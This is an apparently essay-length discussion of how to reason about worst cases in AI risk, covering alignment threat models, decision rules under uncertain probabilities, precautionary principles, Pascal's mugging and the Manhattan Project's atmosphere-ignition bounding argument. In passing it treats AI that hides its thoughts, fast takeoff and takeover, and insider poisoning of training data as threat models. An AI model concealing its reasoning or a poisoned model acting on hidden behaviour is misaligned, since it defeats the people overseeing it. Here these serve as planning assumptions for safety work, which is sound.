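The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. They didn't have to believe somebody was always listening, because a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one. Alignment researchers reason the same way when they look for methods that would work without global coordination, or develop a training method that doesn't rely on interpretability tools (tools for working out what goes on inside a model). They may well expect to have some of both.

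These researchers make no claim about what will happen, so they can agree that their scenario is unlikely and still work on it. They do have a problem if the hard case has no solution, or if it doesn't include all the difficulties of the easy one. A fast takeoff, for example, may not include all the difficulties of a slow one.

Suppose designers accept all of Yudkowsky's own conservative assumptions at once, from a takeoff of hours to an AI that hides its thoughts. Perhaps no plan would survive them all, which is the impossible problem he warned engineers about. The assumptions would then give the designers no reason to prefer a careful plan to a careless one, although in the real world the careful plan might have saved them.

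Working on a problem can be useful even if it turns out to be impossible. The cryptographer in Shlegeris's example expects either to find a method that works or to learn that people must keep eavesdroppers off the line some other way. Similarly, if researchers found that no method can align an AI whose thoughts are unreadable, they would have a strong reason to work on reading its thoughts. They could then drop the one assumption that its thoughts are unreadable, provided that someone takes on the job of making them readable.

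Choosing a plan is harder when the hard case has only poor solutions. A plan that is good enough for the hard case will also be good enough for the easier cases it contains, but the least bad plan for the hard case may be a poor choice overall. Suppose plan A has a 10% chance of success in both an easy world and a hard one, while plan B has a 9% chance in the hard world and a 90% chance in the easy one. Plan A is better for the hard world, but plan B is better overall if the easy world is more than about 1.2% likely, because 9% + 81% × 1/81 = 10%.

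### Working where effort counts most

A researcher with one career to spend may care less about which world is likely than about which world her work could change. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, almost flat near 0% and 100%, and steepest in the middle. Let x be the progress people make on alignment minus the difficulty of the problem, in suitable units. The chance of success is

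p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The slope of this curve is the gain in p from a little more progress:

dp/dx = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))² = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%. A small advance therefore does about 25 times as much good when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%.

A project's value also depends on the probability of the world it helps in. Suppose an optimist thinks the problem is 80% likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of success, and 20% likely to be hard, with a 50% chance. She puts the overall chance of success at 89%. A project that helps only in the easy world is worth 0.8 × 0.0099 = 0.0079 per unit of progress, and one that helps only in the hard world is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, about six times as much. So she should prepare for the hard world, even though she thinks the easy one is more likely.

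A pessimist might give an 80% probability to a world where success is 1% likely, and 20% to one where it is 50% likely. She puts success at only 11% overall, but her two products are the same as the optimist's, so she should prepare for a better world than she expects. Shlegeris credits this half of the argument to a piece by Yudkowsky, in which a character who knows about security won't spend time on small improvements to a careless project because the project has so little chance of becoming secure.

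This reasoning favours worlds with roughly even odds, and it never favours the very worst world, where good work fails as surely as bad. It also breaks down if the even-odds world is too improbable. For someone choosing between that world and one where success is 99% likely, the break-even probability is

0.0099 / (0.25 + 0.0099) = 3.8%

An optimist who thinks the hard world is less likely than that should keep working on the easy one. Shlegeris recommends answering the objection that a scenario is far-fetched by pointing to leverage, but that answer fails if the scenario is unlikely enough.

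The calculation assumes that the same effort produces the same progress in every world. If progress took ten times as much effort in the hard world, the optimist's sixfold advantage would disappear. The advantage would also shrink if most other researchers were already working on that world. The logistic shape is a guess as well, and a curve steepest at 10% would lead both of them to work on a different world. But even if the numbers are rough, it makes sense for optimists to study how things could go badly.

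### Small failures and late plans

A terrorist could join the team that labels the training data for an AGI and poison the data. Shlegeris doesn't think this very likely, but he guesses that there are about a hundred scenarios as plausible as this one. If each had a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

If a hundred independent failure scenarios each have a 0.01% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 1%. If each has a 0.1% chance, removing one lowers the total by about 0.09 percentage points, which is worth doing if it sacrifices less than about a thousandth of the value the disaster would destroy. Guarding against all hundred may therefore be sensible even though nobody should expect any particular one, such as the one involving a terrorist. Shlegeris calls the habit of looking for such failures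 "Murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law, and thinks it is probably worth some people's time.

Ryan Greenblatt contributed the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own plans. Shlegeris gives it one sentence, and a reviewer complained that he had not related it to the rest of the list. The fallacy seems to support correcting estimates rather than assuming the worst. If similar projects took on average one and a half times as long as planned, planners should expect a two-year project to take three years, unless they have already allowed for delays.

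The correction has to be based on the track record of the thing being forecast. Safety researchers may finish late, as people with plans usually do, but Todd found that AI has recently progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Someone who assumed that everything runs late would rightly allow more time for her own work, but would then undermine that correction by also assuming that AI will arrive later.

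### Worley's rule

Researchers sometimes have to make assumptions that evidence is unlikely to settle soon. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) proposes choosing the assumption that leaves the smallest risk of a missed danger. He expects AGI to end in great success or catastrophe, with little in between. He argues that people lose comparatively little if researchers wrongly reject a sound method, because safe AGI only arrives later, but could lose almost everything if researchers wrongly trust a faulty one.

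Worley first applies the rule to the question of whether there are moral facts. Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie, so both can have what they want. Suppose that there are no moral facts, but an AI believes that the Golden Rule (treat others as you would have them treat you) is one. It might reason that Alice can't really want cake because she doesn't want others to eat it, and that Bob can't really want pie for the same reason, so neither would get dessert. An AI that stayed open-minded would be less likely to overrule people because of a moral fact that doesn't exist, and it could still learn from moral facts if there are any. Worley therefore recommends designing AI on the assumption of moral scepticism, which leaves the question open.

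His other case is whether AGI will have a mind. Methods that deal only with an AI's program and behaviour should work either way, while methods that engage with its understanding of the world would fail if it has no mind. Under the rule, designers should therefore assume that it has none. But Worley recommends the opposite, because he thinks methods limited to program and behaviour will probably fail anyway. They optimise a measure of what people value, and under strong optimisation the measure stops matching what people value. In colonial Hanoi, for example, officials paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

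Methods aimed at a mind might not escape this problem, since people would still have to judge by some outward sign whether the methods had worked. The reversal also exposes a gap in the rule, because Worley at first counted only the failures that would follow if the assumption were false. People who trust a method that fails for any other reason have missed a danger too, so the rule should count every way the method could fail. Worley's qualification "all else equal" also has to limit the rule, because researchers who reject every method will never trust a faulty one but will never align an AI either.

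His premise that delay costs comparatively little is reasonable if everyone waits while researchers look for a better method. It is much weaker if somebody else may go ahead. Suppose a company has a method with a 70% chance of working and could find one with a 95% chance by waiting. Meanwhile a careless rival, whose method has a 20% chance, may build AGI first. If the probability of that is r, waiting gives a chance of success of

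0.95(1 − r) + 0.20r = 0.95 − 0.75r

This falls below 70% once r is more than a third. Above that point, the company does better to use the method it has, because a false alarm now adds some chance of extinction to whatever else people lose by waiting. For a group of governments able to stop both companies, r would be near zero and Worley's premise is much safer.

### Which worst cases deserve attention

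All of this assumes that somebody has picked a scenario worth discussing. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) looks at how people argue when they know only that something could happen. People make what he calls a "mere possibility argument" when they oppose an action only because it can lead to something bad, or support it only because it can lead to something good.

Such arguments can be sound. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Nobody has any reason to think it is loaded, but he should still listen to a person who says that it might be. The trouble is that people can argue like this about anything, since almost any action could start a conflict that ends in a war. Hansson wrote about nanotechnology, where both supporters and critics relied heavily on what might happen, and he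 offers two tests:

- **Alternative effects.** Look for an opposite effect that is no less plausible and at least as important. Brain implants might allow somebody to control people's behaviour, but they might also help disabled people to regain movement and sensation.
- **Alternative causes.** Ask whether the effect is just as plausible without the action. Nanotechnology may widen the gap between people who have it and people who don't, but so may any other useful technology that gets the money instead.

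If the two possibilities matter equally, they cancel out, and the original argument is void without its opposite being proved.

The bare possibility that AGI could cause human extinction isn't enough to decide whether one company should build it. AGI could also prevent extinction, for instance by stopping an engineered pandemic, and if people know only that both are possible, the two possibilities cancel out. Another company might also build AGI if this one refrains, in which case extinction may be no less plausible. The test of alternative causes has much less force for governments that could stop every company, since nobody would be left to build AGI instead.

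The governments would still have to weigh extinction against rescue. To break that tie, somebody has to explain why one is more plausible than the other, perhaps by showing that training tends to produce dangerous models, or that people have other ways to stop a pandemic. The argument would then rest on more than mere possibility. This seems the right use of Hansson's tests, which rule out weak arguments but can't replace evidence. Betz makes a similar point in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), calling such symmetry arguments weak and preliminary because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete.

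Betz is more concerned about the possibilities that people leave out. He points out that scientists have neither shown many scenarios to be consistent with current knowledge nor shown them to be false. In 2001 the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, based its range of future sea levels entirely on models that didn't represent the melting of polar ice sheets, although nobody had shown that the sea could not rise above that range. Betz finds a related gap in an argument that the Large Hadron Collider could not create a dangerous black hole, because refuting every scenario that people have proposed doesn't refute the ones nobody has thought of. He still considers the collider presumably safe.

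He is just as strict about alarming results. A model built on false assumptions can produce events that could never happen, so its output alone doesn't prove that they are possible. People also can't justify a decision by choosing one scenario and ignoring the rest. An auditor estimated that dismantling Germany's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion. The operators had set aside €38.3 billion, and the responsible minister took the report to mean that this was enough. The minister had picked a convenient scenario, but picking the most frightening one without a reason would be the same mistake.

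If people keep every scenario that nobody has ruled out, the list can grow very long. Betz accepts this for climate policy in *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009), arguing that if scientists can't find a firm upper limit to warming, governments should cut emissions even more drastically. People can rule out very little about AI, so the same policy there would soon lead back to Yudkowsky's impossible problem.

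Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, would instead take a scenario seriously if it is consistent with knowledge that approximates the basic way things are. He argues that Betz's standard is too demanding to use in practice. Climate models from about 2010 could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic's main overturning current this century only if given about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. Katzav thinks ignoring a collapse for that reason would be irresponsible, because the models had serious known faults. Climate scientists agree on much of the basic physics, but AI researchers have less shared basic knowledge, so his standard would probably leave them with a long list of scenarios too.

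Sometimes the general picture is wrong, and no choice of scenario within it will help. GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, published a conversation in which the investor Jaan Tallinn compared AI safety work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, said he understood the wish to be conservative about dangerous possibilities but was more concerned that the bomb comparison itself might be wrong.

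In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) want to add numbers to the list. They propose that one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium, in a scenario that specified the street corner in Atlanta and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues expect their method to temper excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because a vivid but implausible story would get a low probability.

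That depends on whether the underwriters can recognise an implausible story about AI. Betz warns against taking probabilities from experts when nobody has shown that they have relevant experience. Underwriters know a great deal about what bombs do to buildings, but nobody has experience of an AI takeover. Their estimates of loss may still be useful, and having a separate group give the probabilities should at least stop people who write frightening stories from deciding for themselves how likely those stories are.

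## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are disputed

People who agree on which scenarios to take seriously may still disagree about how likely they are. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to let the developers of a new technology proceed, restrict their work or halt it. The technology is either safe or dangerous, and her experts dispute the probability of danger. Everyone accepts the losses below, which are in invented units.

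| Option | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1,000 |
| Restrict | 20 | 300 |
| Halt | 250 | 250 |

Halting loses 250 in both cases because people go without the technology. Restricting itself loses little, but it prevents only part of the harm.

The regulator still needs a rule for turning these losses into a choice. The main candidates, which the next few paragraphs explain, give different answers:

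| Rule | What she compares | Proceed | Restrict | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Worst loss | 1,000 | 300 | 250 | Halt |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall from the best choice | 750 | 50 | 250 | Restrict |
| Hurwicz's rule, half the weight on the worst | Mix of worst and best losses | 500 | 160 | 250 | Restrict |
| Expected value, danger 1% likely | Average loss | 10 | 22.8 | 250 | Proceed |
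| Expected value, danger 5% likely | Average loss | 50 | 34 | 250 | Restrict |
| Worst expected loss, danger 1% to 10% likely | Highest average loss in the range | 100 | 48 | 250 | Restrict |

The choice of decision rule can matter as much as the assumption about the danger. A regulator who thinks the danger is 1% likely will proceed if she goes by expected value and halt if she goes by maximin.

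### Where the rules come from

Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, and here it means halting, which guarantees a loss of no more than 250. It also suits a contest with an opponent who will bring about the worst outcome if they can. But compared with restricting, halting reduces the loss by only 50 if the technology is dangerous and increases it by 230 if the technology is safe.

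With these losses, maximin leads to the same choice as assuming the technology is certainly dangerous. Someone who says "assume the worst" may therefore be using a decision rule without realizing it, while her critics argue with her about the facts.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is how far its result falls short of the best result available in the same circumstances. If the technology is dangerous, the best choice is to halt, so restricting has a regret of 300 − 250 = 50. If it is safe, the best choice is to proceed, so halting has a regret of 250. Unlike maximin, this rule counts what people lose through needless caution.

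Its weakness is that adding an option nobody wants can change the answer. Suppose the regulator could also replace the technology with a substitute, which would lose 400 if the technology was safe but only 40 if it was dangerous, because insurers would pay most of the bill. The best result in the dangerous case is now 40 rather than 250, so the largest regrets become 960 for proceeding, 260 for restricting, 250 for halting and 400 for the substitute. Under this rule, the regulator should now halt rather than restrict, although the substitute ranks only third of the four options and the losses from restricting and halting have not changed.

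The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes, with the weights set by how pessimistic the decision-maker wants to be. If the weight on the worst outcome is w, the scores are 1,000w for proceeding, 20 + 280w for restricting and 250 for halting. These are also the average losses expected by someone who thinks the danger has probability w. But w describes the regulator's pessimism rather than the technology, so evidence that the technology is safer gives her no reason to change it.

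Under expected value, evidence does change the answer. If p is the probability of danger, proceeding and restricting have the same average loss when

1,000p = 20 + 280p

which gives p = 20/720, or about 2.8%. (The threshold formula for the worse error gives the same figure, with a false alarm costing 20 and a missed danger 700.) Halting becomes better than restricting only when p is above 230/280, or about 82%. So the disagreement between an expert who says 1% and one who says 5% affects the decision, while a disagreement between 5% and 50% would not.

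The philosopher John Broome recommends using expected value even when the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) quotes his advice to "do your best with probabilities and values". The usual worry is that a plan that looks best on a best guess of 1% may look terrible at 10%, a figure equally consistent with the evidence.

The economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the standard account of a rule for people who have a range of probabilities instead of one. A regulator using this rule works out the highest average loss each option could have under any probability in her range, then picks the option for which that loss is lowest. If her range for a danger is 1% to 10%, she acts as if the danger were 10% likely, which is conservative if missing a danger is the worse error.

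This rule uses more of the evidence than maximin does, but it lets the most pessimistic expert she takes seriously determine the decision. If one more expert persuades her to extend the range to 90%, the worst average losses become 900, 272 and 250, and she has to halt. Mogensen and Thorstad object to the rule for this reason, and think the more moderate probabilities should count as well.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for leaning towards the worst case. One is that people who can't give sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are sharp. A regulator might restrict the technology for either reason, but how she should respond to new research depends on which reason she has. Suppose scientists establish that the danger is exactly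 1% likely. If she was pessimistic only because she had a range of probabilities, she should now proceed. If she gives bad outcomes extra weight, say by treating a 1% danger as though it were 3% likely, she should still restrict the technology, because her weighted losses are 30 for proceeding and 28.4 for restricting.

### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but she would have to fly there at once. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, while the worst outcome of taking the New York job is being stuck with dull work. Maximin therefore requires her to stay in New York, no matter how safe the flight is or how much she would prefer Chicago. By the same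 reasoning, she could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

Harsanyi traces the problem to a failure of continuity. As an accident becomes less likely, it should count for less and eventually stop determining the decision. Under maximin, it can determine the decision as long as it remains possible. If new evidence cut the chance of danger in the regulator's case from 10% to one in a billion, she would still have to halt.

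The example works partly because aviation has a long safety record, so the traveller knows that a crash is very unlikely. The regulator may have no such record. Harsanyi's case shows that it is foolish to use maximin when the worst outcome is known to be improbable, but that doesn't settle what to do when nobody knows. (He would tell her to form her own probability and use expected value. By his account, maximin and its relatives were the prevailing view among decision theorists only until the mid-1950s, when people noticed what the rules implied.)

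A better argument against maximin is that the regulator rarely knows nothing at all. If her experts all put the danger between 1% and 10%, restricting has a lower average loss than halting at every one of their estimates, and at any probability below 82%. If she followed maximin and halted, she would be ignoring the one thing the experts agree on, which is that the danger is between 1% and 10%.

Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible answers, but he says this happens only when expected value would do about as well. If he is right, the useful question is how to recognise those cases without knowing the probabilities.

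### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Harsanyi was reviewing *A Theory of Justice*, in which the philosopher John Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. Rawls has them use maximin, but he didn't recommend it for everyday decisions. Gardiner (2004) gives his three conditions for using it:

- the people choosing have no information about the probabilities, or good reason to doubt what they have;
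- they care little about what they could gain by taking the risk;
- the risky options have outcomes they can't accept.

Under these conditions, the traveller should go to Chicago, because she knows roughly how safe flying is and cares a lot about the better job.

Gardiner restricts his "core" precautionary principle to cases that meet all three of Rawls's conditions. Precautionary principles, which are common in environmental law, are roughly rules that people should guard against serious harm before scientists have proved the danger. Gardiner argues that climate change meets the conditions. Some of the predicted outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt change. As for the gains, he cites an estimate that stabilising emissions would take about 2% of world production. He also quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that with a 2% loss, American income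 per person would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

The principle is narrower than maximin. Suppose a loss of 1,000 would be unacceptable and a loss of 300 would be painful but bearable. Rawls's conditions then rule out proceeding, since the regulator gives up at most 20 by restricting. They don't support halting instead of restricting, because restricting has no unacceptable outcome and she could give up another 230 by halting. So she restricts the technology, although maximin applied to the whole table would have her halt it.

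Existential risks all meet the third condition, because human extinction is unacceptable if anything is. They differ on the other two. Analysts have reasonable statistics for asteroid strikes, so they can use expected value and don't need Rawls's conditions. For AI the probabilities are seriously doubtful, but whether people care little about the gains depends on what they would have to give up. Testing a model for another month before release probably meets that condition, but halting AI research for decades probably doesn't, since it could delay large improvements in millions of people's lives, a possibility that Stewart (2025) raises in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. A halt might also delay protection against other existential risks, in which case both halting and continuing could lead to an unacceptable outcome.

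In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) object that real decisions are very different from the one Rawls describes. His choosers face two well-defined options, one of which has a tolerable worst case, and they are all in the same position, so one person could decide for everyone. Climate policy has no single decision-maker. A government that cuts emissions quickly may lose the next election to a party that won't cut them at all, or polluting industries may move abroad. And nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free global energy system would look like. Steigleder and colleagues conclude that climate ethicists should stop arguing from catastrophe in this way.

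That seems to go too far. Their objections show that a precautionary principle can't choose between ambitious policies that have serious risks of their own, but it can still rule out doing nothing when there is a cheap measure with a tolerable worst case. Gardiner himself claims little more than this, since he recommends starting with measures that save money or cost little, and says it is hard to know how to strike the balance beyond them. But the objection applies fully to "halt AI", which could mean many different policies. Nobody can enter a loss of 250, or any other figure, in the table until they have said who would halt, for how long, and what everyone else would do meanwhile.

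*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's principle on other grounds. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and claims that they match people's intuitions better than his principle does. It also denies that these practices can be ranked from weak to strong. Even if the paper is right, Rawls's conditions may still identify some of the cases in which caution is justified, though not all of them.

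Precautionary principles can also be hard to state without contradiction. Stewart extends a result by the philosopher Martin Peterson about a rule that forbids an act if it is more likely than an alternative to lead to catastrophe, but rules out neither act if both are equally likely to. Suppose two medical treatments each kill 1% of patients. The first cures 90% and leaves 9% as they were, and the second cures 9% and leaves 90% as they were. Under the rule, a doctor may choose either. This conflicts with the widely accepted principle that, other things being equal, we should make better results more likely, which requires her to choose the first.

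Letting the doctor use other considerations to break ties would easily repair this particular fault, and Stewart grants that a defender of precaution may want to do so. But he also extends Peterson's result for a second version of the principle, which has no such clause. He proves that the contradictions remain even if the principle is reserved for deep uncertainty, or for outcomes whose values nobody can compare, though some people had hoped these restrictions would avoid them. The first part of the rule is also still open to Harsanyi's objection, since it would forbid an act that raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion, however much good the act would do.

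### Tiny chances of enormous losses

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson examined what he called the catastrophe principle, which says that the mere possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe is enough to justify a remedy. He objected that the remedy might lead to catastrophe too. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring militarist governments to power, which could start a nuclear war. The principle would then forbid both cutting emissions and not cutting them.

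Manson's target is a rule that ignores probabilities, but expected value has trouble with very small ones too. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magical powers to kill a trillion people. You think there is one chance in a billion that he is telling the truth. The average loss from refusing is then

1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1,000 lives

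and you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you decide that his story is a thousand times less likely than you first thought, he can threaten a thousand times as many people. He never has to offer any evidence.

The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Infinite values make expected value useless for comparing options. As the philosopher Alan Hájek points out, someone who ignores Pascal and goes for a hamburger still has some chance of ending up a believer, so going for a hamburger also has infinite expected value. This is another reason to treat human extinction as a finite loss.

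Even a finite loss can be so large that tiny differences in probability determine the decision. Suppose that a disaster would destroy a trillion units, that proceeding has 3 chances in a billion of causing it, and that restricting has 2 chances in a billion of causing it indirectly. The average losses are 3,000 for proceeding and 2,020 for restricting (2,000 from the disaster and 20 for the restriction). Swapping the two probabilities would make proceeding the better choice. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart, so the decision would depend on something arbitrary, such as which argument the regulator heard first.

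Many defenders of precaution therefore say people should ignore dangers below some minimum plausibility. Shue, who writes on climate ethics, calls this an anti-paranoia requirement, and Gardiner restricts his principle to realistic outcomes. Such a minimum would rule out the mugger's threat. But a regulator should apply it to the total danger rather than to one scenario at a time, or she could dismiss all of Shlegeris's hundred small failures because each falls below it.

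Critics sometimes compare worrying about AI to giving in to Pascal's mugger. The comparison fails for people who put the danger at 5% or 10%, because probabilities that high justify a cheap precaution even without astronomical stakes. It is fairer when applied to someone who puts the chance of disaster at only one in a million but supports an expensive precaution because the future might be enormous, since that argument depends entirely on multiplying two numbers nobody can check.

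### Aiming for a good enough result

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, have developed a different approach for long-term planning. They run computer models many times to see how each plan does across a large set of possible futures. They look for a robust plan, meaning one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of those futures. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls the underlying rule robust satisficing. The decision-maker decides what result would be good enough, then chooses the option that would achieve it in the widest set of circumstances.

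Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 in which Lempert and David Robalino compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. Lempert and Robalino couldn't test every possible setting of their economic model, so they used a search program to pick 1,611 plausible combinations. They then varied the five settings that mattered most and measured each policy's regret in each future. The combined policy could do better than a tax alone if people's preferences varied and the technology either became cheaper with scale or spread as people learned about it by using it. Policymakers learned what their choice depended on without anyone having to settle the probabilities first.

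Suppose the regulator applies this to her own table. She considers every probability of danger from 1% to 10% and calls an option good enough if its average loss is no more than 50. She chooses to restrict because restricting meets this standard across the whole range, while proceeding meets it only from 1% to 5%, which is 44% of the range, and halting never meets it.

Her choice depends heavily on where she sets the standard. If she will accept an average loss of no more than 25, proceeding is good enough on 17% of the range and restricting on only 9%, so she should proceed. The stricter standard leads her to the riskier option because she can meet it only by gambling that the danger is small. If she will accept an average loss of 100, both options are good enough across the whole range, and she needs another way to choose.

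Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper worry, that robust satisficing tacitly relies on probabilities. To say that proceeding is good enough on 44% of the range, the regulator has to give every figure between 1% and 10% equal weight. But if she thinks they are equally likely to be correct, her overall probability of danger is their average, 5.5%. She could then have used expected value instead, with average losses of 55 for proceeding and 35.4 for restricting.

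Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, though they aren't sure it will persuade people. The evidence may support only an imprecise opinion, which the whole range of probabilities represents, rather than one correct probability somewhere in the range. In that case, measuring part of the range doesn't mean assigning a probability to it. The reply doesn't help when an analyst counts futures instead of probabilities, as Lempert's group usually does, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

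They are more confident about how to define "good enough". They compare the probabilities in the range to voters. If 60% of voters prefer some mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone, the tax can still win an ordinary election when two similar mixtures split the 60%. If voters can approve of as many options as they like, similar options don't take votes from each other. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, provided that the standard for approval stays fixed. Lempert's group usually defines a good result as one with small regret, so an extra option can change the winner, as the substitute technology did. Lempert and his colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards.

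For catastrophes, a fixed standard seems clearly better. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that if runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable, it would still be a catastrophe even if people discovered they could never have prevented it. Nobody would have any regret in the technical sense, since no available choice would have done better. If the regulator sets the standard at a loss of 300, restricting and halting both meet it whether or not the technology is dangerous, and proceeding doesn't. She can then choose between those two on other grounds, as she also would under Gardiner's principle.

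No one knows whether planners who work this way make better long-term decisions, because the methods are too recent for anyone to have observed the policies' long-run results.

### Asking for more confidence when more is at stake

Under every rule in the table of choices, the choice stays the same if all the losses are a hundred times larger or smaller. A regulator who restricts a technology that could kill a million people also has to restrict one that could kill ten thousand, if the other losses shrink in proportion. In *Confidence and decision*, the decision theorist Hill (2013) proposes a rule that does take the size of the losses into account. It requires a decision-maker to have more confidence in a probability judgement before she uses it when the stakes are larger.

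Hunches are good enough for small decisions, but for large ones people should rely only on beliefs they are very confident in. In an article about Hill's work, the Global Network for Advanced Management (2017) contrasts climate findings based on decades of research with an uncorroborated hunch that climate change is a Chinese conspiracy. Governments shouldn't base environmental policy on that hunch.

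Climate science also shows how people can hold beliefs about one quantity with different degrees of confidence. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) lists climate scientists' findings from a 2021 assessment of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Their best estimate was 3°C. They had high confidence that the figure was likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C and virtually certain to be above 1.5°C. They had only medium confidence that it was very likely to be below 5°C. A planner whose decision calls for high confidence can rely on the lower limit of 1.5°C but not on the upper limit of 5°C.

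Suppose the regulator has a hunch that the danger is 1% to 2% likely. She is fairly confident that it is between 1% and 10%, and she is highly confident only that it is between 0.1% and 90%. She could combine Hill's proposal with the rule of worst expected loss by using a wider range for a bigger decision:

| Size of the losses | Range she uses | Proceed | Restrict | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
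| A hundredth of the original | 1% to 2% | 0.2 | 0.256 | 2.5 | Proceed |
| The original | 1% to 10% | 100 | 48 | 250 | Restrict |
| A hundred times the original | 0.1% to 90% | 90,000 | 27,200 | 25,000 | Halt |

This matches how careful people often behave. An engineer may try out a new alloy in a garden gate because a colleague thinks it is strong, but she will want test results before using it in a bridge. The same approach also gives the regulator a reason to treat a small trial differently from a worldwide release, even if she thinks both are equally likely to go wrong. People who always use expected value object that she is being inconsistent. Hill (2019) answers that the standard theory gets much of its standing from its supposed fit with intuitions about rational choice, so intuitions that conflict with it should count too.

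The proposal leaves people to decide how much confidence a given stake requires, and they may disagree about that as much as they did about the probabilities. It is also most demanding for existential risks. If the stakes are as high as possible and nobody has high confidence in any figure, the range of probabilities runs from 0% to 100%. The rule of worst expected loss then becomes maximin again, and the regulator has to halt however remote most of her experts think the danger is.

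She can avoid that if somebody gives her an upper limit she can trust. If she is highly confident that the danger is at most 82% likely, she can restrict instead of halting, and if she is highly confident that it is below 2.8%, she can proceed. For the largest decisions, a firm upper limit may therefore be more useful to her than a more accurate best estimate.

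## Using pessimistic assumptions to bound a risk

Analysts can sometimes put a firm upper limit on a risk by using a bounding argument. They replace every uncertain quantity in a calculation with the most dangerous value that physics allows, then check whether disaster would follow. If it wouldn't, the true values can't cause a disaster either, so nobody has to find out what they are.

Suppose a lift cable holds 2,000 kilograms and ten people get in. If no passenger could weigh more than 150 kilograms, the load can't exceed 1,500, so there is no need to weigh anyone. With fifteen passengers, the same assumption allows a load of as much as 2,250 kilograms, but that doesn't show the cable will break, since fifteen people of 75 kilograms would weigh only 1,125. A bounding argument can therefore rule out a danger, but an analyst whose worst case ends in disaster has learned little about how likely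 the disaster is.

An analyst who bounds a risk assumes the worst to find out whether she can ignore the risk. This differs from maximin, in which a regulator acts as though the worst will happen.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Edward Teller, one of the physicists designing the first atomic bomb, raised the possibility that it would set fire to the air. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, his calculations reportedly suggested that the explosion's heat might trigger runaway nuclear fusion in the atmosphere. He took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division.

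Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote up the answer in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. But hot air also loses energy, because its electrons emit radiation that escapes easily through the transparent air around it. A fire could spread only if fusion supplied energy faster than radiation removed it, so the physicists compared the two rates at each temperature.

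They knew the rate of loss fairly well but not the rate of gain, and they adopted a deliberate policy of exaggerating the danger:

- Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react. The physicists assumed a reaction every time two nuclei touched, which gave each nucleus an effective target area of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). When other researchers had fired neutrons at nitrogen, the reactions peaked at only about an eighth of a barn.
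- Nuclei repel each other electrically, so slow ones rarely touch. The more pessimistic of the report's two calculations ignored this.
- They credited every reaction with 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), again as the most dangerous assumption.
- They supposed that the products of each reaction left all their energy on the spot, where it would keep the air hot.
- They left out several effects that might have wasted part of the bomb's energy.

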